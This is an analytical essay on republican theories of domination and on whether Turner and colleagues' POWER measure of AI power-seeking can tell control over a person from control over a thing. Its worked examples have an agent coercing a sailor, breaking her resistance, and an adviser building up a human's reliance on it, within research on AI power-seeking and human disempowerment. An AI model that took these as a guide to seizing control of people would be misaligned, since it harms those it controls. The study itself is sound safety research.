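Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), defines domination slightly differently from Pettit. He requires that the dominated person depend on the relationship, so that she could not easily leave it, and that the other party hold arbitrary power over her. Power is arbitrary in his sense if no effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone constrain it. If officials strictly follow a discriminatory law that its victims had no influence on, Pettit would call this domination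 because the victims do not control the law. Lovett would not, because the law constrains the officials and so their power isn't arbitrary in his sense.

Critics object that the republican definition gives too much weight to possibilities. Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could easily rule his community but prefers to live apart from it. Kramer doubts that the giant makes anyone unfree, because he is so unlikely to interfere. Kramer and Ian Carter propose to measure freedom by the combinations of actions open to a person and the probability that others will prevent them. A slave who has to flatter her master to keep her choices cannot both be rude to him and marry, so even a theory of non-interference can account for her loss. Pettit replies that if a lower probability of interference made people freer, slaves could gain freedom by flattery. This dispute is mainly about whether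 domination reduces freedom. Both sides accept that the master and the giant could interfere, and a measure that includes only what they are likely to do would capture almost none of that ability.

Thomas Simpson has argued that the definition makes domination inescapable, because no institution can remove the possibility that enough people acting together could overpower a person and the officials who are supposed to protect her. Pettit replies that people who could act together but have not organised themselves are not yet an agent, and would dominate her only once they became one. This reply requires anyone applying the definition to decide which groups count as agents.

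Clarissa Hayward and Steven Lukes disagree about whether domination requires an identifiable agent in *Nobody to shoot* (2012). They consider people whose lives are clearly constrained although no one in particular seems responsible. Hayward is willing to call this domination, while Lukes argues that the word applies only to what agents do or could do. The republican definition fits Lukes's view, since it refers to another agent's capacity to interfere. If Hayward is right, the definition leaves out domination that results from institutions nobody directs.

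### Mastery, and when it becomes power over people

Mastery is control over things and processes that have no goals or choices of their own. An engineer who can raise or lower a river with a dam has mastery over the river. The water may be hard to control, but unlike a person, it can't comply or refuse. *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) points out that a person who receives a command still decides whether to obey it, even though she may suffer greatly for refusing.

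Michel Foucault similarly distinguished capacities exerted over things from power relations between people. The distinction becomes less sharp when someone uses force. Guards who order a prisoner out of a cell leave him the choice of disobeying, but if they carry him out, they handle his body much as they would handle a sack. On the republican account, they interfere with his choices in both cases because he, unlike a sack, has choices to lose. Power over people therefore differs from mastery over things because it affects an agent with options of its own, whatever method is used.

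The literary scholar C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that what people call humanity's power over nature is really power that some people exercise over others, using nature as the means. His examples included aeroplanes and radio, whose owners can refuse to let other people use them, or can use them to bomb people or broadcast propaganda. He thought contraception also gives people alive now power over later generations, because it lets them decide who will exist. Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno made the related claim in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947) that people study nature in order to dominate both it and other human beings. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Herbert Marcuse held that the scientific control of nature also provides the concepts and instruments for controlling people.

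The dam example tests this claim. Suppose that nobody lives downstream. The engineer then controls the river but has power over no one. Now suppose that a farmer settles there and needs 60 units of water a year to grow rice but only 20 to grow wheat. The engineer can release any amount between 0 and 100 units. She has the same control over the water as before, but now she also decides whether the farmer can grow rice, wheat or nothing. If the farmer has a well that supplies 60 units, he can grow either crop without her. If he has no well but can take her to court for holding back water, he depends on the river, but she cannot cut him off at will. If he has neither a well nor a legal claim, she dominates him, even if she releases 100 units every year.

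Lewis's claim is therefore true of a technology when other people's options depend on it, they have no adequate substitute, and those who control it can restrict access or turn it against them without their consent. It is false when these conditions fail, as they do for someone who drains her own garden. A technology can also reduce some people's power over others. The farmer's well, which is also a form of mastery over nature, ends his dependence on the engineer. Brey (2007), in *The Technological Construction of Social Power*, examines how technical systems empower some people and disempower others. Lewis's three examples do not establish how often mastery over nature becomes power over people, which is an empirical question.

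Lewis's argument about generations is harder to avoid, because no later generation can control an earlier one. He was right that the decisions of the living give them power over those who come later, but those decisions can give later generations more options as well as fewer. A vaccine that eradicates a disease, for example, affects everyone born afterwards without their consent, but it leaves them able to do more.

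### The view that Turner and colleagues chose

For the dispositional view behind POWER, Turner and colleagues cite Faridun Sattarov's *Power and Technology* (2019), a philosophical study of how technology can be powerful. Sattarov distinguishes four views of power:

| View | What power is | An example with a dam |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | One agent exercising power over another | The engineer gets the farmer to plant wheat by threatening to hold back water |
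| Dispositional | The power to bring about outcomes, whether or not the agent uses it | The engineer can release anything from 0 to 100 units |
| Systemic | What networks and institutions enable or prevent people from doing | Water law gives dam owners more say than farmers |
| Constitutive | What makes people the agents they are | Living by the dam's schedule turns settlers into rice growers |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the systemic and constitutive views in similar terms. It also reports the critical theorist Martin Saar's argument that the systemic view is only a more sophisticated form of the view that power belongs to individual actors, since it still describes power as operating on individuals. The constitutive view differs more from the others, because on that view power shapes who agents are and what they want.

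Turner and colleagues' choice suits their question, which is about "power to". Their definition is close to Abizadeh's. He tests whether an agent has the power to obtain an outcome by asking whether the outcome would occur if the agent favoured it. The optimal value of a state measures roughly the same thing by degree for each reward function, and POWER averages these values. Like Abizadeh's test, POWER counts abilities that, like Mill's legal powers, serve goals the agent doesn't have.

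One difference concerns luck, which Barry defined as the probability of getting what one wants without trying. In the terminal state of Turner and colleagues' map, the agent can do nothing, yet with uniform rewards it has a POWER of 1/2. In the right-hand states, where POWER is 2/3, an agent that stayed put would also average 1/2, so the ability to choose adds 1/6. Barry would call the other 1/2 luck. Subtracting the luck would not change which state ranks higher in this example.

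The choice also has a drawback that follows from Sattarov's own position. According to a review of *Power and Technology* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he thinks the various views of power each bring out a different side of a complex phenomenon, rather than being rivals of which only one can be correct. He also thinks that the dispositional power of people differs radically from that of things, because people are responsible for what they bring about. Turner and colleagues adopt the idea of an ability to achieve goals without this distinction. In their example, a physically restrained person has little power because she finds most goals harder to pursue. That is true whether a captor has tied her up or a fallen tree has trapped her, but only the captor has power over her.

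### What a formal account of domination must represent

A model that is to represent domination needs a second agent, besides the one whose power it measures. It must also describe her options, including those she never takes, since the slave whose master lets her marry may decide to stay single. Next, it has to show that another agent could change these options, and not just whether that agent does so. Finally, it must show whether she controls this capacity. The four cases below differ in these respects:

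| Case | Second agent | Her options | Who can change them | Her control over this | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A landowner has a harvesting machine | None | None | Nobody | None | No |
| A drought threatens a farm | The farmer | Which crop to grow | Nobody | None | No |
| A friend keeps the key to the drinks cupboard | The drinker | Whether to drink tonight | The friend | She can end the arrangement | No |
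| A kindly master owns a slave | The slave | Where to live and work, whom to marry | The master | None | Yes |

Control is the hardest of the four to express formally because it concerns how one agent's capacity depends on another agent's will. Suppose the master can adopt either of two policies. Under the indulgent one the slave may marry or stay single, and under the strict one she must stay single. He can interfere because he can adopt either policy and the two leave her with different options. She controls this ability if she could do something, such as leaving or going to court, that would make the strict policy unavailable to him. If she can only make him less inclined to adopt it, she has influence over him but no control over his power. The drinker does have control over her friend's power, because the friend can refuse her the key tonight but has to return it once she has given a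 day's notice.

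## Can the theorems' measure tell control over a person from control over a thing?

POWER gives control over a person and control over a thing the same score whenever both offer the agent the same choices with the same probabilities. This follows from the definition, so a modeller can't avoid it by describing the person in more detail. People often behave differently from machines, which can change the score, but a machine that behaved like a person would change it by the same amount.

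### What the score depends on

POWER at a state depends on the futures the agent can bring about from there and the distribution of goals used for the average. Under any one goal, a state matters only through its reward and the share of discounted future time the agent spends there. If the state is a room, the definition has no term for whether the room is empty or holds a prisoner.

Suppose the states of two models match one to one, with the same transition probabilities between matching states. Every policy in the first model then has a counterpart in the second that spends the same shares of time in the matching states. If matching states also have the same rewards, the highest total reward is the same in both models. If matching reward functions also have the same probability, the averages are equal, and so is POWER. Turner and colleagues prove a version of this as a lemma, in which renaming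 the states in the same way in both the futures and the distribution of goals leaves the average unchanged. When rewards are independent draws from one distribution, renaming the states doesn't change the distribution of goals, so only the futures need to match.

### A boat and a sailor

A boat will sail to one of three islands and stay there permanently. An agent's reward depends on which island the boat reaches, and its rewards for the three islands are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

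Suppose first that the boat is empty and an autopilot steers it towards the first island. An agent without access to the autopilot gets the first island's reward whatever it does, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent with access can pick the best of the three islands, so its POWER is 3/4. Control over the autopilot therefore adds 1/4 to the agent's POWER.

Now suppose a sailor steers the boat and is about to sail to the first island because she likes it best. Without control over her, the agent again gets the reward of the first island, and its POWER is 1/2. Then the agent finds a threat that makes her obey every order. It can now send her to any of the three islands, so its POWER is 3/4. Control over the sailor therefore also adds 1/4 to its POWER.

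The model includes the sailor's preference only as part of the transition function, where it determines which island the boat reaches by default. If she liked the second island best, the default would change, but the agent's score would still be 1/2.

### The sailor's side

Unlike the autopilot, the sailor has goals. If her rewards are also independent and uniform, she gets 3/4 on average when she chooses the island. If the agent chooses and its goals are unrelated to hers, its favourite island is random from her point of view, so she gets 1/2 on average. She loses 1/4, as much as the agent gains. The agent's POWER rises from 1/2 to 3/4 whether it takes control from the sailor or the autopilot, and the calculation doesn't use the sailor's rewards.

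How much she loses depends on how the agent's goals relate to hers:

| Agent's goals | Sailor's average reward when she chooses | Sailor's average reward when the agent chooses | Agent's POWER with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as hers | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Unrelated to hers | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Opposite to hers | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

An agent with the opposite goals sends her to the island she likes least, so her reward is the smallest of three draws, which averages 1/4. In the first row she loses no reward but can no longer decide where to go, like the slave of the kindly master.

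Recording any of this requires a separate calculation for the sailor. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) takes this approach, measuring how wide a range of goals humans, rather than the AI system, can attain. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) defines power differently for an AI system that can only give advice and for the human it advises. The human's power is what she can guarantee for each goal she might have, whatever the adviser says. The adviser's power is how far it can move the world from the course she would have taken by default. Oberman argues that a single measure for both would either count the human's own resourcefulness as the adviser's power or miss advice that changes nothing yet but closes off her options.

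Under his definition, a sailor who obeys every order can guarantee herself only the island she likes least. Its value to her, averaged over her possible goals, is 1/4 in all three rows, including the one where the agent happens to want what she wants.

### Why permutations make freedom and coercion interchangeable

A modeller could write the difference into the states, so that the second island becomes "the sailor is on the second island against her will", but this changes the calculation only if such a state is rewarded differently from others across the whole set of goals. The theorems rule that out by counting every reassignment of rewards equally. For each reward function that gives 10 to leaving her free and 0 to forcing her, another swaps the two values and counts just as much.

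An example from Thorstad shows how much these reassignments ignore. He can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values gives an agent that mildly likes robbery and abhors helping. He then adds blackmail and murder, at −150 and −500. Helping now has the highest value in only six of the 24 ways to assign the four values, and adding more crimes would shrink that share. Thorstad argues from this that such counts are little evidence of how an actual agent will behave. The example also shows that the count depends on how many outcomes of each kind there are, whatever they contain.

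The same holds for harmless outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state on Turner and colleagues' map with Dreamland, a large network of states the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state could stand for something trivial, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. An agent that can choose which of nine sheep to think about for ever has a POWER of 9/10, while an agent that can send a sailor to any of three islands has a POWER of 3/4.

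Thorstad sympathises with the reply that any sensible agent would see the states of Dreamland as more or less the same and value them alike, but points out that this reply gives up the counting argument because it relies on what the states are like. Anyone who wants the count to treat coerced states as special also gives up the argument, for the same reason.

### Goals that treat coercion differently

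Unlike the theorems about "most" goals, POWER is defined for any bounded distribution of reward functions. Suppose the agent objects to forcing a person to do something. It still attaches a uniformly distributed reward to each island, but it subtracts 1/2 from the second and third when it would have to force the sailor to go there. With this distribution, POWER distinguishes control over the person from control over the thing, because control over the sailor raises it from 0.50 to only about 0.54, while control over the autopilot, which needs no force, still raises it to 0.75.

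However, it separates them by how much the agent wants to use its control. Suppose another agent enjoys coercion and adds 1/2 to the second and third islands instead of subtracting it. Its POWER with control over the sailor is about 1.17. Both agents can send her to the same islands, and she can do equally little about it, yet the cruel agent gains far more POWER from controlling her. John Stuart Mill deplored his legal power over his wife, but that did not reduce it. A measure of power over the sailor would have to give both agents the same score.

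Putting all the weight on the sailor's own goal doesn't distinguish controlling her from controlling a thing either. The agent then gains nothing by controlling her, even though she loses the ability to decide, because she was already sailing to the island it wants. It also gains nothing by controlling an autopilot already set for that island.

The theorems' count over reassigned rewards favors forcing the sailor even when the original distribution is scrupulous. The scrupulous distribution exempts the island she chose for herself from the penalty, and reassigning the rewards moves the exemption to a different island. This gives three versions of the distribution, one for each island. Suppose the agent must decide at the outset whether to leave her alone or force her to one of the other two islands. Forcing her is optimal with a probability of about 0.21 in the scrupulous version and about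 0.90 in each of the other two, so it is more likely than not to be optimal in two of the three versions.

An asymmetric distribution can improve prediction. If developers had good evidence that a system's goals included a strong aversion to coercion, the lower score would correctly suggest that the system has little to gain from controlling people. But no distribution of the agent's goals can represent the sailor's loss, because such a distribution does not describe her options or goals.

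### People who resist

So far the sailor has obeyed every order, and defenders of the measure could fairly object that this leaves out what makes people different. Unlike most things, people refuse, remember how others have treated them, and join forces. Such behaviour changes the transition function, which POWER depends on. Controlling people would then normally give a different POWER value from controlling things, even though the definition doesn't mention people.

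The reply is correct about POWER's sensitivity to resistance. Suppose that the sailor refuses an order with probability p and sails to the first island instead. The agent gets its best island with probability 1 − p and the first island otherwise, so its POWER is

(1 − p) × 3/4 + p × 1/2 = 3/4 − p/4

If she refuses four orders in ten, this comes to 0.65. But an autopilot that jams with probability p and then heads for the first island leads to the same equation. Other kinds of resistance have mechanical counterparts as well:

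| Sailors | Autopilots | Agent's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| She obeys every order | It accepts every setting | 0.75 |
| She refuses four orders in ten | It jams four times in ten | 0.65 |
| She refuses four in ten, but the agent can repeat the order every day until she obeys | It jams four times in ten, but the agent can restart it every day until it works | 0.75 if the agent is fully patient |
| A second sailor can take over, and each refuses four times in ten, independently | A second autopilot can take over, and each jams four times in ten, independently | 0.71 |
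| Two sailors agree to refuse together, four times in ten | Two autopilots share a power supply that fails four times in ten | 0.65 |
| She refuses every order | It always jams | 0.50 |

The fourth and fifth rows show what the sailors gain by acting together. The agent fails with probability 0.4 when they act together, but only 0.16 when they act separately, because then both must refuse. Their agreement lowers the agent's POWER by 0.06, the same amount as the shared power supply does.

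Oberman's model of advice has the same structure. The next state follows the adviser's direction with probability ε and the human's own plan with probability 1 − ε, so ε corresponds to 1 − p here. He also lets ε change as people get used to the advice:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

The rate η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. His example is a driver who at first checks an assistant's directions and a year later could not find the route alone. With η = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, someone who follows 40% of the advice will follow 54% after one round and 62% after two, approaching 75% over further rounds. This reliance belongs in the state, as any memory does. The same equation could also describe a stiff rudder that loosens with use and rusts when idle.

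An overseer who reads the agent's reward function is harder to compare to a thing, because things rarely respond to an agent's goal. But if engineers built an alarm that reacted to it as the overseer does, the agent's average reward would again be the same with either one.

The reply therefore shows that POWER reflects how hard something is to control. This difficulty often differs between people and things, but it doesn't reliably separate them. A timid sailor who refuses one order in ten gives the agent more POWER (0.725) than an unreliable autopilot that jams six times in ten (0.60). The difference also disappears when control over a person is most complete, since a sailor too frightened ever to refuse is equivalent to a perfect autopilot.

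In such a model, people affect the agent's score as obstacles or as means. Repairing the autopilot that jams four times in ten raises POWER by 0.10. Breaking the resistance of the sailor who refuses as often, or replacing her with a reliable autopilot, raises it by the same amount. Oberman compares an adviser's growing influence over a human to acquiring resources, because influence gained now lets the adviser steer more later. In his worked example, the adviser earns approval in each round, and its best policy never builds up the human's reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen.

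People can also compete with the agent for resources. Turner speculates that optimal agents tend to come into conflict with humans because resources are finite and humans want them for purposes that most possible AI reward functions don't include. But the calculation of the agent's POWER still leaves out the sailor's interests. If she burns the boat's fuel for her own purposes four days in ten, the agent loses as much POWER as it would from a leak that empties the tank equally often.

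### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney compares sets of attainable lotteries instead of averaging over goals. He calls it inclusion when one set contains all of another, and interiority when it extends beyond the other in every direction. Permuted inclusion and permuted interiority apply the same tests to a relabelled copy of the smaller set.

If the outcomes are the three islands, an agent without control has only one lottery, which gives the first island a probability of 1. With control, it can bring about any lottery over the three. Control gives the agent more power by inclusion, whether a sailor or an autopilot steers the boat. It doesn't give the agent more power by interiority, because no lottery can give the first island a probability above 1. If the boat would otherwise go to each island with a probability of one third, control would increase power by interiority too, whether the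 randomness came from a moody sailor or a faulty autopilot.

Resistance also has the same effect here as it does with POWER. If the sailor refuses four orders in ten, the agent can bring about every lottery that gives the first island a probability of at least 0.4. Breaking her resistance makes all the other lotteries available, and so does repairing an autopilot that jams four times in ten.

Inclusion differs from POWER once the outcomes record what happens to people. Suppose there are six outcomes. In three, an empty boat is on one of the islands and the sailor is at home. In the other three, she is on one of the islands against her will. One branch gives the agent control over the autopilot, and the other gives it control over the sailor. Neither branch's set of lotteries contains the other's, so inclusion does not rank the branches, whereas each branch has a POWER of 3/4 when rewards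 are independent and uniform.

Oberman starts from a similar comparison, ranking one position above another only if the first offers every future the second does. He treats POWER as one of many ways to turn such sets of futures into numbers, but objects that it needs a distribution of goals. Without that distribution, the scrupulous agent and the cruel agent have equal power over the sailor, because the same futures are open to both. Comparing futures without reference to goals fits the republican view better than POWER does.

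But inclusion doesn't single out people either. It also fails to rank control over one autopilot against control over another that serves three different islands. Any difference between outcomes can prevent a ranking, and inclusion treats the difference between a free person and a coerced one like any other. The agent's lotteries also don't show what the sailor could have done for herself.

Permuted inclusion removes even this difference. Swapping each outcome that has an empty boat for the matching one that has the coerced sailor turns one set of outcomes into the other, so the two branches give equal power. Tarsney intends this result because he wants a notion of power that helps predict what an agent will do when its goals are unknown. He concludes that power in this sense should not depend on which particular outcomes the agent can bring about.

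In another of Tarsney's examples, a group of friends orders a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each is so deferential that anyone who asked for something else would get it. By his definitions, each friend has absolute power over the order, since each could bring about any choice of toppings. He uses the case to show that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. It also shows that we can't tell why other people comply from an agent's set of lotteries, since the set would be the same whether the friends gave way out of fear or kindness.

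### A measure for predicting behaviour

Tarsney's purpose suggests a defence of all these measures. Police who want to predict burglaries need to know what is in each house and how good its locks are. They don't need to know what the loss would mean to the owners, because a typical burglar doesn't consider it. Similarly, Turner and colleagues set out to describe the statistical tendencies of optimal policies, so their measure can ignore whatever doesn't affect those tendencies.

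Suppose that an agent can take control of either the autopilot or the sailor equally easily, and that nothing is known about its goals. A measure that scored coercion lower would suggest that the agent will prefer the autopilot, but there is no reason to expect that. An agent with random goals is equally likely to choose either, so the equal scores correctly describe its incentives. They may even be a reason for concern, because they mean that an agent with no particular regard for people would find an obedient person as useful as an equally capable machine.

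This succeeds as a defence of the definition. A measure of an agent's incentives isn't defective for leaving out a moral difference that has no effect on them. How well the measure predicts behaviour depends on whether real agents are as indifferent to that difference as the symmetry assumes. Thorstad doubts that they are. He argues that it isn't mere luck that he values helping the old lady above robbing her, and that a highly intelligent system with reasonably good training data wouldn't need luck either. If he is right, a symmetric distribution predicts too much coercion. Krakovna and Kramar's restriction to goals that fit an agent's training partly addresses this problem, but only for states the agent encountered in training.

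The defence also limits what we can infer about people from the measure. Thorstad notes that POWER matches none of the three senses of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes, and that an agent could seek POWER to benefit humanity.

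## What changes when every agent has goals of its own?

A model can record what the sailor loses only if it gives her rewards and a POWER of her own. Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner proposed a way to do this in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong. They wanted to reason clearly about when AI agents disempower humans, and noted that no formalism yet described the power of several interacting agents.

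### POWER in a Bayesian game

Their setting is a Bayesian game, a standard model of players who may not know exactly what the others want. Each player first receives a type, which here is a private goal. The types come from a joint probability distribution that all players know, so a player's own goal can tell her something about the others' goals. All players then act at once, and each gets a reward that depends on her own goal and on everyone's actions. A strategy gives a player's action, or the probabilities of her actions, for each goal she might have.

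Now fix everyone's strategy. Write fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ) for the reward that player i can expect if her goal is tᵢ and she takes action aᵢ, averaged over the goals the others might have and what they would then do. Her POWER is

POWER(i) = average over tᵢ of [ highest fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ) that any action aᵢ offers ]

A player's POWER is the best she could do for each of her possible goals, averaged over those goals, while the other players keep to their strategies. Her own strategy does not appear in the formula. In an MDP, POWER is defined for a state. Turner explained in the post's comments that in a single-round game, the other players' strategies replace the state as the agent's situation.

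This definition allows goals to be correlated, so it can handle an overseer who reads the agent's reward function, a case the MDP theorems do not cover. The overseer becomes a player who knows from his type where the agent's favourite state is. The agent then ends up in the left-hand state whatever its goal, even if it plays as well as it can, so with uniform rewards its POWER is 1/2 instead of 3/4.

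Turner has since added a warning to the copy of Stavrianos's post on Turner's website. The post treats reward functions as goals, which Turner now considers a serious misconception about how AI works, because rewards change a system during training rather than specifying its goals. The mathematics stays the same, but a player's type has to represent what a system pursues, which may differ from what its developers rewarded.

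### When one player's gain is another's loss

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards add up to the same number c whatever they do. Stavrianos and Turner prove that the players' POWER then adds up to at least c, and to exactly c if and only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof compares each player's POWER with the reward she actually expects. POWER assumes the best action for every goal, while her strategy may choose a worse one, so her POWER is at least as high as her expected reward. The expected rewards of all the players add up to c, because the rewards do so in every outcome. Hence

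sum of POWER ≥ sum of expected rewards = c

The two sums are equal only in a Nash equilibrium, where every player already does the best she can for each of her goals, given the others' strategies. Any excess over c is the total of what each player could gain by changing only her own strategy.

Matching pennies is a simple example. Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ann gets 1 if the sides match, Ben gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0, so c is 1.

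| Ann's strategy | Ben's strategy | Ann's POWER | Ben's POWER | Sum | Expected rewards (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads half the time | Heads half the time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Always heads | Heads half the time | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1, 0 |

When Ann always shows heads and Ben chooses heads or tails with equal probability, he wins only half the time, but his POWER is 1 because he could win every round by showing tails. When both always show heads, Ann wins every round, and Ben could win every round by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1. They can't both win every round, but each player's POWER is calculated as if the other player wouldn't react.

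The sum of the players' POWER falls as their strategies become harder to exploit, because each player's POWER depends on how much the other's strategy lets them win. Suppose g is the least Ann's strategy can get her, whatever Ben does. Ben's best reply holds her to g and gives him c − g, which is his POWER. Mixing heads and tails evenly guarantees Ann 1/2 and leaves Ben 1/2, while always showing heads guarantees her nothing and leaves him 1. Stavrianos wrote in the comments that improving your actions doesn't affect your own POWER but lowers your opponents'.

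That is true only if "improving" means becoming harder to exploit. Suppose Ben always shows heads while Ann mixes evenly, for a sum of 1.5. Ann notices and starts to show heads every time, which raises her expected reward from 1/2 to 1. She now plays better against Ben's actual strategy, but the sum rises to 2 because he could exploit her in turn. Stavrianos and Turner suggest that POWER becomes increasingly scarce as agents get smarter. This follows only if smarter agents also come closer to equilibrium.

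The constant-sum condition also rules out goals that vary independently. Because the players' rewards must add up to a fixed total, one player's rewards cannot change while everyone else's stay the same. If the players' goals are independent, each player can therefore have only one goal, which leaves POWER with no range of goals to average over. Goals can differ from game to game only if they change together, as they would if a coin toss before each round decided whether Ann or Ben wins if their moves match. The theorem thus covers agents in direct opposition, but not an AI system and a human whose goals are unrelated.

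### The discussion below the post

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi was "underwhelmed" by the result. He thought it was nearly obvious that better play in such a game leaves the other players less room to get what they want. Turner replied that it had not been obvious to him. He had expected the sum of POWER to be constant whatever the players did, and at first he didn't believe the theorem. He had also tried defining power as what a player can enforce against the best efforts of all the others, but decided this wasn't quite right. He was excited by the chance to prove an old intuition with a measure that mirrors the one for single agents. The intuition was that when agents' goals conflict, one agent's gain in power must eventually become another's loss.

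Shimi then became somewhat more favorable to the idea. He had read POWER as a measure of whether a player will win, but it measures how well she could do if everything else stayed fixed. He also pointed out a drawback of the definition. We have to know what the other players will do to compute a player's POWER, but not to work out what she can enforce against all of them.

Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the players' total POWER is greatest when everyone plays worst. He proposed defining a player's "useful power" as her share of the total. In the matching-pennies table, the shares would be equal in the top and bottom rows, and Ann would have 1/3 to Ben's 2/3 in the middle row. Turner thought this would mislead, since the shares always have the same sum even though total POWER varies. The shares would also hide that, when both players always show heads, each could be certain of winning if the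 other kept doing so.

### Shared and partly shared goals

Stavrianos and Turner use "power-scarcity" for the broader idea that, in games with several agents, one player's gain in POWER tends to reduce another's. In reply to a reader, Stavrianos said they had proved this only for constant-sum games and conjectured that it holds beyond them. At the opposite extreme, where all players have identical rewards, they "suspect" that each player has her best-case POWER, which is the POWER she would have if all the others did exactly what suited her.

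This suspicion needs a further condition, because identical goals make it possible for everyone to have best-case POWER at once but don't ensure it. Suppose that Ann and Ben each get 1 if they pick the same one of two cafés and 0 if they don't. If both always go to the same café, each has the best-case POWER of 1. But if each tosses a coin, each has a POWER of only 1/2, and this is also a Nash equilibrium, since neither can do better against a coin toss. A follow-up post, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), makes the weaker claim that the outcome with the highest common payoff is best for every player, and notes that there is no clean way to express this in terms of POWER.

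The aim of the follow-up is to place games between the two extremes. Its main measure, α, compares the best total reward in any one outcome with the total if every player could have her own favourite outcome:

α = (highest total reward in any outcome) − (sum of each player's highest reward)

α is 0 if one outcome is best for every player, and negative otherwise. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The best total is 4 and the players' highest individual payoffs add up to 6, so α is 4 − 6 = −2. In matching pennies, α is −1 with payoffs of 1 and 0 but −2 with the post's payoffs of 1 and −1, so comparing games requires a common scale for rewards. The post notes that adding one implausible but hugely beneficial outcome, such as a lottery win, can also change α drastically.

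An alternative measure is the covariance of the two players' rewards, which takes account of how they play. It is negative if one player tends to do well when the other does badly, and it is −1 in the prisoner's dilemma when both choose by tossing a coin. But if neither player randomises, it is 0 however opposed their goals are. No theorem connects either measure to POWER, and the post lists the connection to POWER-scarcity as an open question.

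The prisoner's dilemma also shows a difficulty with the idea of scarcity. If both players cooperate, each has a POWER of 3, because each could exploit the other. If Ann then defects, Ben's POWER drops to 1, while hers stays at 3. In a one-round game, a player can reduce the others' POWER but can never raise her own, because hers depends only on what they do. She can seek POWER only if her actions lead to later situations with different prospects. Stavrianos and Turner planned to extend their definition to such games, and Edouard Harris has since applied POWER to simulated grid worlds with two agents, one representing a human and the other an AI.

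In *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, Stavrianos also developed a measure of how much each player's action affects an outcome. A player's IMPACT is the change in the expected outcome when we learn what she did, given what we already knew about the influences on her choice. Suppose several players toss coins and everyone is paid the number of heads. Learning that one coin landed heads raises the expected payment by 1/2, and learning it landed tails lowers it by 1/2, so the IMPACT of each toss has a variance of 1/4. Stavrianos proves that the variances of the players' IMPACT never add up to more than the variance of the outcome, though he describes this as his own unreviewed work. He conjectures that IMPACT amounts to a change in POWER.

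The two ideas also differ in another of his examples, where each player tosses a coin and everyone wins if the number of heads is odd. Any player could reverse the result by turning her coin over, yet learning how one coin landed leaves the chance of winning at 1/2, so every player's IMPACT is zero. A player who always does the same thing also has zero IMPACT, because watching her tells us nothing new. IMPACT depends on how much a player's behaviour varies in practice, not on what she could have done instead.

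### Games with several equilibria

Stavrianos and Turner's definition assigns each player a single POWER value once we know everyone's strategy. To define a player's POWER for the game itself, we need a rule for picking the strategies, and a Nash equilibrium is the obvious choice. This works in two-player constant-sum games, because von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a player's expected reward is the same in every equilibrium. In other games, it can differ between equilibria.

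Suppose that Ann and Ben want to meet, either at the harbour or at the museum. If they meet at the harbour, Ann gets 2 and Ben gets 1. If they meet at the museum, Ann gets 1 and Ben gets 2. If they miss each other, both get 0. The game has three equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Ann's POWER | Ben's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go to the harbour | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both go to the museum | 1 | 2 | 3 |
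| Each goes to their own favourite place two times in three | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Which player has more POWER depends on the equilibrium, even though the options and payoffs are the same in each one. In an MDP, by contrast, the POWER of a state is unique because all optimal policies have the same value.

The ambiguity becomes more serious when the game is part of a longer one. Suppose Ann can take a walk by herself, worth 1.5, or go and meet Ben. Going to meet him leads to more POWER than the walk if they would meet at the harbour, but less in the other two equilibria. So we can't say whether her action seeks POWER until we know which equilibrium would follow, and a power-seeking theorem for several agents would need a rule for determining that.

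*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* avoids having to select an equilibrium by assuming what people believe. In its model, each person has fixed expectations about how other people will behave, based partly on social norms, and expects the AI system to do the worst that its past commitments allow. The system works out how people would act on these beliefs before it chooses its own policy. If the modeller assumes a custom of meeting at the harbour, both players go there, so the answer is unique but depends on the assumed custom.

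Oberman instead measures what a person can guarantee whatever the other party does, which is close to the idea that Turner tried and dropped. Ann can guarantee herself an average of 2/3 by going to the harbour one time in three, and Ben can do the same by going to the museum one time in three. These numbers are unique because the calculation treats the other party as an opponent in a zero-sum game. That is a sensible precaution when the other party is an adviser who may be manipulative, but it ignores that Ann and Ben both want to meet.

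Logicians describe a similar idea without using rewards. In *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames* (2026), an agent has an alpha power over a set of outcomes if one of its actions guarantees an outcome in that set. Ann can guarantee that she will be at the harbour, but she can guarantee a meeting only together with Ben. An "actual power" is the exact set of outcomes that an action leaves open. If Ann goes to the harbour, that set consists of meeting Ben there and missing him, and Ben decides between the two. Both notions can be defined without an equilibrium, but they don't measure how much power Ann has.

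### Results from 2025 and 2026

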